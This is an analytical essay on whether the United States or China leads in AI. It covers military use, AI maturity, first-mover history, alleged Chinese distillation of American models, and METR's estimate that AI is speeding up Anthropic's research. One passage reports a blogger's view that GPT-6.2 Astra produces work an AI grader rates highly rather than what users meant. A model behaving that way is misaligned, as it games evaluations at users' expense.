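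There is less evidence of militaries using AI than of their demand for it. The Pentagon's annual report found that in 2024 the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for AI-driven warfare. It had gone further by 2026, when Chinese exercises used AI to recognise targets, distribute fire among weapons and support commanders, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA's summary of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. The commission also notes that Chinese researchers think a shortage of realistic and varied data is holding back recognition by unmanned systems. Exercises show that a military can operate a system under conditions it controls, but they don't establish that the system works against an enemy.

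On the public evidence, neither the United States nor China clearly leads in military use of AI. The United States has given more of its staff access to strong commercial models than China is known to have done, while China's records show broad and rapid experimentation. These facts aren't directly comparable, and neither shows whose forces would fight better because of AI.

### What secrecy hides

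The Chinese purchase records leave out classified projects. The PLA published them largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, so they may also miss much of what established arms makers build. They don't show which requests led to working systems. Outsiders will also struggle to check the analysis. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests are no longer online and that they left out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive.

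Links between the labs and the Chinese state are equally hard to judge. The House committees reported that people associated with a Chinese military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the unit and Z.ai, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), but did not say what the visitors discussed. They also found that the PLA wanted DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, but did not identify any real operation that had used DeepSeek.

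Both governments have good reason to hide their best cyber tools, because a target that learns of a flaw can repair it. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether either had already found or used the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. Outsiders also cannot tell how long American officials knew about the weaknesses before December, because the companies are keeping the dates secret.

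## Whether AI is still in its infancy

Whether AI is still in its infancy depends on which part of AI one considers. Most businesses are only starting to reorganise their work around it, but the best models can already do mathematics and programming that few people can. Some people think AI is in its infancy, with most of its development or effects still to come. They say it is too early to ask who leads, because today's order may count for little.

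### Who says it is early

The most precise version of the claim comes from Dan Ives, who follows technology shares for the brokerage Wedbush. In August 2026 he told CNBC that the industry was only about 10 to 15 percent of the way through the AI revolution, according to Financial Express. He pointed to a shortage of chips, with demand at 13 or 14 times supply by Wedbush's estimate. He also said that each dollar of capital spending could bring in $5 or $6 of revenue across the technology industry. These figures are reasons to expect more construction, but they don't measure how much better AI can get, and his percentage came without a definition of 100 percent.

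Banyan Hill's *The AI Revolution Has Barely Started* bases a similar view on how companies use AI. It quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which calls adoption "broad and shallow" because many companies use AI but few use it everywhere. Most estimates also put AI below 4 percent of companies' technology spending, a share that cloud computing had reached by the same point in its boom. That comparison depends on the start date chosen for each boom. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026) argues that the United States may be ahead today, but that the race is a marathon and still far from over.

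Heads of technology companies also tend to expect most of AI's benefits to come later. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who predicted in April 2026 that AI would reinvent every customer experience. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more guarded in December 2025, saying that the timing of the economic value was uncertain, which creates a risk of investing too much or too little.

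Nearly all of these people gain if others believe them. Ives's name is on a fund of AI shares, Banyan Hill publishes investment newsletters, Aberdeen manages other people's money, and Amazon rents out computing power. An investor who thinks a boom is 10 percent complete will pay far more for a share than one who thinks it is 90 percent complete. The claim that AI is in its infancy also helps companies excuse disappointing products. It could still be true, but the number of people in the industry who repeat it is poor evidence for it.

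A group with less commercial interest in AI gives a mixed assessment. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, in November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the panel, said that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. The panel also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", so by its account AI has matured as a consumer product but not yet as a business.

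### What "10 percent through" would require

Analysts often describe a technology's progress with an S-curve. Performance improves slowly while inventors learn what works, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears some limit. The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

level = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the year in which the technology reaches half of L, and r sets the speed of growth. A technology is 10 percent through its development when its level is a tenth of L, so nobody can calculate the percentage without knowing L.

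The table shows two technologies with r = 1. One has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 12.3.

| Year | Level with a ceiling of 100 | Level with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 12 | 88 | 426 |
| 15 | 99 | 937 |

In year 5 both technologies stand at about 0.67, and only an extremely precise measurement could show that one will end up ten times better than the other. By year 8 the technology with the low ceiling has reached 12 percent of that ceiling, which is within Ives's range, while the other has reached just over 1 percent of its own. Their levels still differ by only about an eighth. The difference becomes obvious around year 10, when they stand at 50 and 91.

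Watching for a slowdown doesn't help much. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so a technology at 10 percent of its ceiling still grows at 90 percent of its initial rate. The margins of error in AI scores would easily hide that difference. A technology far below its ceiling can also approach it within a few years. With r = 1, it takes 2.2 years to go from 10 to 50 percent and another 2.2 years to reach 90 percent.

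Benchmark scores level off when a test runs out of harder questions, so a plateau doesn't by itself show that AI has matured. AI agents fixed 4 percent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified in late 2023 and now fix 96 percent, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scores follow an S-curve even if ability rises at a constant rate forever. A model that gains 14 ECI points a year would go from 10 to 90 percent on ARC-AGI in about a year and a half. The same rise would take almost four years on WeirdML, which mixes easy and hard tasks.

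AI appears to be at very different stages depending on how its use is measured. The table shows Banyan Hill's figures on companies and Microsoft's estimate of how many people use generative AI.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies that report a measurable benefit from AI | Nearly 30% |
| Working-age people worldwide who use generative AI | 18.8% |
| Companies' technology budgets that go to AI | Under 4% |
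| S&P 500 companies that publicly report an AI metric they track regularly | About 2% |

A selectively chosen measure could probably support the claim that AI is 10 to 15 percent of the way along. Even the budget percentages are hard to interpret, because AI will never take up an entire technology budget, so 4 percent may be further along than it looks. Ives's figure is implausible if it refers to the share of eventual users AI has reached. More than a billion people use AI, and if they were only 10 percent of the eventual total, that total would exceed the world's population.

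### Settled and unsettled designs

Another way to judge a technology's stage is to ask whether its makers have agreed on what to build. James Utterback and William Abernathy's *A Dynamic Model of Process and Product Innovation* (1975) describes how industries change as they age. At first, firms sell very different products and compete on what they can do. Later, they settle on a standard product and compete more on cost, largely by improving how they make it. Early cars, for example, ran on steam, batteries or petrol before petrol engines became the norm.

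Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman developed the idea in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), drawing on the history of cement, glass and minicomputers. In their account, a breakthrough sets off a period of competition between designs, which ends when one becomes dominant. Improvement is then gradual until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. They counted a design as dominant only if it took more than half of new sales or installations and kept that share for at least four years, so a dominant design can be identified only in retrospect.

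AI passes this test in one respect. Almost every leading language model with a public design is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers have been the standard for well over four years. Makers of closed models keep many details secret, but there is little sign that they have abandoned the basic design.

Labs have not settled on how to train these networks. For years they relied mainly on scaling, or using ever more data and computing power. The AI100 panel thinks labs are running short of new, high-quality data and that scaling has become too expensive for the most advanced models. It expects the next gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

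If the panel is right, labs are nearing the limit of one method, but not necessarily of AI. The switch to reasoning models in September 2024 suggests how a new method can speed up progress as gains from an older one slow. Since then, the highest ECI score has risen more than twice as fast as before. Another new method could speed up progress again, but researchers may not find one.

The product is also changing. Customers now choose between chatbots and agents, and few companies know which form they will be paying for in five years. For routine work, though, labs already compete heavily on price, as Utterback and Abernathy would expect of a maturing industry. Furman also argues, in his interview with Sweet, that fewer and fewer customers need the most capable models. For customers who would gain nothing from a better model, the product is already mature, even if researchers are still improving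 it.

### What the best models can already do

In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a computer-checked version of a more general form of the hypothesis and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AI also writes most of the code at the leading labs.

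Today's general-purpose models prove theorems, write software and draft reports, and that breadth is harder to reconcile with infancy than any single result. A technology's best results can be a misleading measure of its maturity. Computers did arithmetic faster than any human in the 1940s, when computing really was in its infancy, but they did only what their programmers had spelled out.

In software, too, benchmark scores can exaggerate ability. The evaluator METR asked software maintainers to review AI fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected about half, according to Entrepreneur Middle East. Tests can confirm that a fix removes a fault, but maintainers also have to keep working with the new code. The fixes may have come from weaker models than today's, so simply halving the current score of 96 percent would be wrong.

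Progress is fast. The price of output matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, an average 19-fold drop each year. The AI100 panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

This speed fits both an early and a middle stage of development, though people often treat it as proof that AI is young. On a logistic curve, percentage growth is fastest at the start, while the amount gained each year is greatest in the middle. ECI scores can't show which stage AI is in because the size of the index's points is arbitrary. Rapid progress is good evidence only that AI is not yet near the flat top of its curve.

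### Easy questions and household robots

The models that help to prove theorems still make mistakes on tasks that most people find simple. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote an exam of 544 such questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions, the five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent.

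Small error rates become serious when a model has to do many things in a row. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it would do so 98 percent of the time.

The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which excluded the many easy questions that those models never missed. People also make mistakes when they answer hundreds of simple questions, so a model could match humans without scoring 100 percent. The weakness is also shrinking, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months.

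Vision accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Many of the failures are therefore gaps in one skill. *EarthRecord* (2026), a separate test on satellite images, suggests that such gaps persist. It put 226 questions to each model three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20 and inconsistent on only 13. If its errors had been independent across the three runs, it would have been right every time on about 158. Running the model again would therefore fix few of its mistakes.

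Weaker models were much more erratic. Claude Haiku 5.5 was inconsistent on 83 of the 226 questions and GPT-6 Luna on 100. A company that picks a weaker model to save money may find it less dependable than the leading models' scores suggest.

Models can also misjudge what a person wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user meant. He says it is very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. His account rests on his own impressions and other users' comments, but the model he describes shared first place on the ECI.

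Household robots are the clearest case of AI still in its infancy. Robots succeeded at 89.4 percent of tasks in simulations but only 12 percent in real households, according to a summary of Stanford's AI Index in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The two figures may come from different sets of tasks, and both date from April 2026 or earlier. Even if the success rate in homes has doubled since then, robots would still fail at about three out of four tasks, which is too many to be of much use to a family.

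### Use and profit

Most of the business uses that Banyan Hill describes are improvements to things companies already did. Walmart customers who shop with its AI assistant, Sparky, spend 40 percent more per order than those who don't. Sparky may not be the cause, because people planning a big order have more reason to ask for help. Shopify's result was useful but modest. New merchants who received personalised AI guidance were 8 percent more likely to reach five orders within 15 days.

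The history of electricity suggests that shallow use can last for decades after a technology works well. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, although Thomas Edison had opened his first power stations in 1882. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after factory owners had learned to give each machine its own motor and arrange the floor around the flow of work, instead of using one large motor to turn the old system of shafts and belts.

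A visitor to a factory in 1899 could therefore have correctly said that electrification had barely started, even though engineers already made good motors. Banyan Hill's evidence similarly shows that companies have a long way to go in using AI models, but not that the models themselves are at an early stage.

Profit supports a similar conclusion but is harder to interpret. The AI100 panel found that spending on data centres and chips had surpassed that of earlier investment booms, but the economic impact did not show up in companies' returns or in national statistics. Stanford HAI likewise finds productivity gains in narrow tasks but only early, mixed evidence of gains across whole economies.

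Ives disagrees, and told CNBC that recent results from the large cloud companies showed the industry moving from spending to earning. Both accounts could be true. Cloud companies earn money by renting chips to other businesses, so their AI revenue is often another company's AI cost. Whether AI pays depends on whether the customers at the end of the chain earn more from AI than they spend on it.

Low profits are weak evidence that AI is in its infancy, because some of its benefit never appears as profit. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning value beyond what they paid. A mature technology can also make little money. Airlines earned thin profits for decades after manufacturers had settled on the basic design of the passenger jet. Low profits do show, however, that investors who expect large returns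 are relying on future profits.

### The missing theory

Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will hold before building it, but AI researchers have no comparable way to predict what a new model will be able to do. To design their exam, Kelly and colleagues collected popular social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes. They then wrote new questions and ran them on several models to see which questions caused errors. The procedure was sensible, but they needed it only because they couldn't work out the failures in advance.

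Researchers also do not agree on what they are trying to measure. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* observed in July 2025 that no two companies or experts defined "smart" the same way. The tests have improved since then, but index makers still choose different skills and weights.

A technology can be poorly understood without being at an early stage. James Watt's steam engines were at work in mines and mills decades before the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained, in 1824, what limits the efficiency of any heat engine. But Carnot's theory let engineers calculate how much more efficient their engines could become. Until AI has a comparable theory, nobody can say what percentage of its development is complete.

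### Fast models and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the best-developed account of how AI can be both advanced and at an early stage. They expect models to keep improving quickly and call AI a transformative technology. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' abilities will.

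Kapoor and colleagues take the obstacles seriously but want to reform them, and they contrast this view with two others. Many heads of AI companies think superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Some of the industry's harshest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether regulators could safely speed up testing, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. They also cite self-driving cars, which they say meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers. If they are right about the safety record, self-driving technology has advanced faster than society's readiness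 to accept it.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI "normal" in the sense that these technologies are, without denying that such technologies could transform society. Their new essay announces a non-profit organisation to study the obstacles to AI's effects, so they too have an interest in people accepting their account, though a smaller one than a company selling shares has.

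Their claim about the models themselves is more open to dispute. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to verify, where progress has been rapid. In their first trials, leading AI agents tried to conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. That fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. A computer can check a proof or test whether a program runs, but no test can determine what a user really wanted.

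METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but it measured this on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues would expect progress. A stronger objection to their view is that AI may speed up the field without doing open-ended research by itself. If it takes over most of the coding and the running of experiments, human researchers can spend their time choosing the questions. Kapoor and colleagues also tested particular models on particular dates, and they plan to repeat their trials as the models improve.

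Some institutions change quickly. Sales of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, went from nothing to a rate of $2.5 billion a year in nine months. Programmers can adopt it quickly because they work on computers and find out within minutes whether the code runs. A hospital that changes how it diagnoses patients has to wait much longer to learn whether it was right, and a mistake can kill someone. The slow-change argument is therefore convincing for medicine, law and heavy industry, but much weaker for software, which is also the industry that builds AI.

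### Which senses of infancy hold

AI is still at an early stage in household robotics and in how most companies use it, and so is the theory for predicting what models can do. AI is past infancy as a consumer product, and the best models are well past it in mathematics and programming. Their basic design has settled, but training methods are still changing.

AI's maturity is harder to judge by its reliability. The best models now get nearly all simple questions right, but they still can't work unsupervised on long jobs where a single error has serious consequences. This suggests that AI is closer to the middle of its development than to the beginning.

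Ives is probably right that most of the progress lies ahead, since scores are rising this fast with no limit in sight. But his figure of 10 to 15 percent is a guess, because nobody knows where the limit is. Being at an early stage also wouldn't prevent researchers from judging who leads now, because they can compare today's models however much better those of 2036 turn out to be.

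## Whether an early lead lasts

The leader of a young industry often loses its place later, so today's ranking is a poor forecast, but there can still be a leader now. Chinese labs have matched most American advances within four to ten months, and American labs have stayed ahead by producing new ones. The lead could start to grow if AI speeds up research inside a few American companies. The usual estimate of the gap is based on past advances, so it would barely reflect the change for most of a year.

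### First movers and early leaders

*Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, found that 47 percent of pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, had failed. Pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, and they still led in only 11 percent of categories. The paper used records from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Business researchers had believed that pioneers usually kept a large market share, but earlier studies had mostly surveyed companies that still existed. This left out pioneers that had failed and let successful firms describe themselves as pioneers.

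Golder and Tellis found that early leaders, which they defined as the companies with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly, did much better than pioneers. Early leaders entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneers, rarely failed, and ended up with almost three times the pioneers' average share. The comparison is slightly biased in their favor, because a company counts as an early leader only once it has beaten its rivals. Sales of AI are growing quickly now, so Anthropic and OpenAI look more like early leaders than pioneers, and the study gives no reason to dismiss their position just because the market is young.

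*The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005), by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, is less encouraging for today's leaders. Using case histories rather than a statistical sample, they argue that the value of being early depends on how fast the technology and the market change. Where both change slowly, as with early vacuum cleaners, a first mover has a good chance of staying ahead. Where sales grow quickly but the technology changes little, as with Sony's Walkman, a company with enough money can also keep its lead. Where both change quickly, as in personal computers, they think a lasting advantage is very unlikely, though an early company may still profit for a while.

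AI belongs with personal computers in this scheme. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed hands eleven times between March 2023 and November 2026, which fits that classification. But both studies are about companies, and a country can keep its lead even when one of its companies overtakes another.

### How web search changed hands

In web search, a later company overtook the early ones. JumpStation, one of the first search engines to crawl the web automatically, went online at the University of Stirling in Scotland in December 1993 and closed the next year for lack of money. Yahoo's hand-made directory and AltaVista's much larger automatic index then became two of the most popular ways to find things online. Google, founded in September 1998, had a better method, which ranked a page partly by which other pages linked to it. In 2000 Yahoo hired Google to supply its search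 results. Google soon became the most popular search engine and has had about 90 percent of the world market for more than a decade.

In late 1997, web search was about four years old, roughly the age of ChatGPT now. An observer could have correctly named Yahoo as the leader but would have been wrong to predict that it would keep its lead.

Google's lead lasted partly because more users gave it more clicks to learn from, and partly because it paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. If customers can easily switch between AI companies, as Furman argues, those companies' leads are less protected so far.

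The Scottish pioneer of web search vanished, but Yahoo, AltaVista and Google were all American, so the United States led search in most of the world even as the top company changed. The lead in AI has also moved between American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have traded first place, and no Chinese lab has held it.

AI also differs from search. Google's founders began as graduate students with borrowed computers, while a frontier lab now needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, so a newcomer is less likely to take over. On the other hand, anyone can train a rival model on a leading model's answers. The largest difference is that AI models already write most of the leading labs' code, whereas a search engine did little to help Google's engineers invent the next one.

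### How followers catch up

A follower saves a great deal of effort by knowing what works. The analyst scaling01 thinks Chinese labs find it easier to catch up than to discover something new because the leaders have already shown which direction to take. OpenAI showed with o1-preview in September 2024 that a model trained to reason at length could do much better at mathematics, but it kept the details secret. Four months later, DeepSeek announced a comparable model and published its weights and a description of its training, which left other labs with much less to work out for themselves.

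Researchers also carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that people in Silicon Valley also trade technical secrets with friends at other labs after work, and that this is accepted. Chinese labs share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's published models, which he considers an immense advantage that American companies have no answer to. Few researchers have moved from American institutions to China, so job changes probably narrow the gaps between American companies more than the gap between the two countries.

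Open weights spread progress in both directions between the United States and China. When Meta's Llama was the best open model, researchers in both countries experimented on it. Now they mostly use Alibaba's Qwen, and an American lab can read and apply their findings.

Lambert had expected the richest American labs to pull steadily ahead, and their small lead surprised him. One explanation he suggests is that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last.

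### The September 2026 advisory

Distillation is the most disputed way of catching up. A lab sends a stronger model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The lab can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

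American labs restrict access from China. The agencies say the companies got around this through resellers known as "transfer stations", and cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. They also advise American labs to subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers.

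Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but that wouldn't explain GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough, but the mismatched dates suggest that the agencies compiled the list carelessly.

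The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was withdrawn in June, so the public could use it for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve K3 late in training, but K3 can't have got most of its ability from them.

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American firms had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*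 (2026) reports. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is not only a Chinese practice. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But the ministry's defence that distillation is normal is hard to reconcile with the Foreign Ministry's claim of self-reliance. Much of the argument between the governments is about whether distillation is legitimate, which doesn't settle how much Chinese labs gain from it.

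### How much distillation explains

Distillation can't replace pretraining, but it could supply all the data a lab needs for some later stages of training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would have added less than 0.1 percent. But one stage of R1's training used only about 800,000 examples. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 20 times that number.

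The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which says China should trail by 13 months based on compute alone, but that distillation closes about half of that gap. But in an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the models only appear to match, distillation raises Chinese test scores more than it improves the models. The longer lags on private tests fit that view, but the same pattern would appear if labs had practised on public tests.

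Lambert thinks distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, explains much of how open models keep up, but that it is becoming less important as labs rely more on reinforcement learning. His argument is strongest for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. Labs still need something to judge essays or business plans, and a leading American model is convenient for that.

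scaling01 tried to detect distillation from the timing of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, although they have less compute and weaker models to help them. That is a poor match for campaigns that the agencies date from late 2024. scaling01 also offers several other explanations: catching up is easier than leading, the index contains skills that labs can readily train for, and anyone who looks at the fastest Chinese labs is selecting those whose gambles paid off. Distillation probably saves Chinese labs some months, but nobody outside them can say how many.

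Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on the day of the advisory, saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast. That would be roughly true of a lab that only copied, but the Chinese labs also do their own research, and the money they save by copying can pay for more of it.

A lab can distill only a model it can use. If American companies keep their best models for their own staff, distillation can't close the gap between those models and the ones they release.

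### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader that uses its models to build better models could extend its lead. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment. Its staff studied internal test scores, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

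METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out training compute as the cause and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

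Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using its strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the figure conflicts less with a doubling than it seems to. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

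Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. Suppose compute triples each year and better methods raise efficiency sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributes ln 3 = 1.1 a year and methods contribute ln 6 = 1.8, for a total of 2.9. For the total to double to 5.8 while compute still contributes 1.1, methods must contribute 4.7, which is 2.6 times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2 to 3 times.

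Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which they count equally:

pace of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute is unchanged, making discoveries 2.6 times as fast takes 2.6², or nearly seven times, as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. The result is close to what the employees reported, but it depends heavily on the equal weights, which she chose for simplicity.

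Cotra writes that if the speed-up reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the assessment and isn't confident about them.

### Doubts about METR's estimate

The estimate is rough. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4.

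A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's reasons for caution. One is that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. Some of the doubling would then reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which led the ECI for most of that time. The more relevant figure for the gap between the United States and China may therefore be 1.4. METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the speed-up, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

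Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani quote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He says publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster. This implies that rivals could copy at least some of the methods if they knew them.

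The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change of pace. METR also had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished between July and October. Including the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

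Public scores nevertheless appear to be rising faster now. The best ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a rate of about 28 points a year, up from 14. In the meantime, Epoch AI revised GPT-6 Astra's score upwards by 3 points. If it raised June's scores by the same amount, the true rate was closer to 20. Five months is also a short period for estimating a yearly rate.

Faster progress doesn't by itself produce a bigger lead. Epoch AI finds that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as others. Chinese labs soon had reasoning models too, and both countries gained. AI-assisted research could spread in the same way. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. scaling01 also found that Kimi K3 matched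 Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, which makes experiments faster and cheaper.

### A lead that the usual measure would miss

A simple model shows what would happen if the speed-up did not spread. Suppose the leader is 8 ECI points ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year, so both lags are about 7 months. Then the leader's rate doubles to 28 points a year while the follower's stays at 14.

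| Time since the leader sped up | Gap in points | Backward lag | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 8 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 3 months | 11.5 | 6.9 months | 9.9 months |
| 6 months | 15 | 6.9 months | 12.9 months |
| 9 months | 18.5 | 7.9 months | 15.9 months |
| 12 months | 22 | 9.4 months | 18.9 months |

The backward lag doesn't change for almost seven months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up, when both were improving at the same rate. The forward lag nearly doubles over the same period. After a year the gap in points has almost tripled, but the backward lag has grown by only two and a half months. Choosing a different matching rule can change the estimate by more than that.

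If the leader then returned to 14 points a year, the backward lag would keep rising for another 19 months, until it reached 19 months. Anyone relying on this measure would learn the full size of the lead long after the leader had gained it.

The size of the speed-up greatly affects the forward lag but has little effect on the backward lag. The next table shows the position after one year from the same starting point, for speeds within or close to METR's range.

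| Leader's speed | Gap in points | Backward lag | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 13.6 | 8.3 months | 11.7 months |
| 2 times as fast | 22 | 9.4 months | 18.9 months |
| 3 times as fast | 36 | 10.3 months | 30.9 months |

The gap in points is the better warning sign because it starts to grow immediately. Even this warning would come late if the leader didn't release its best models.

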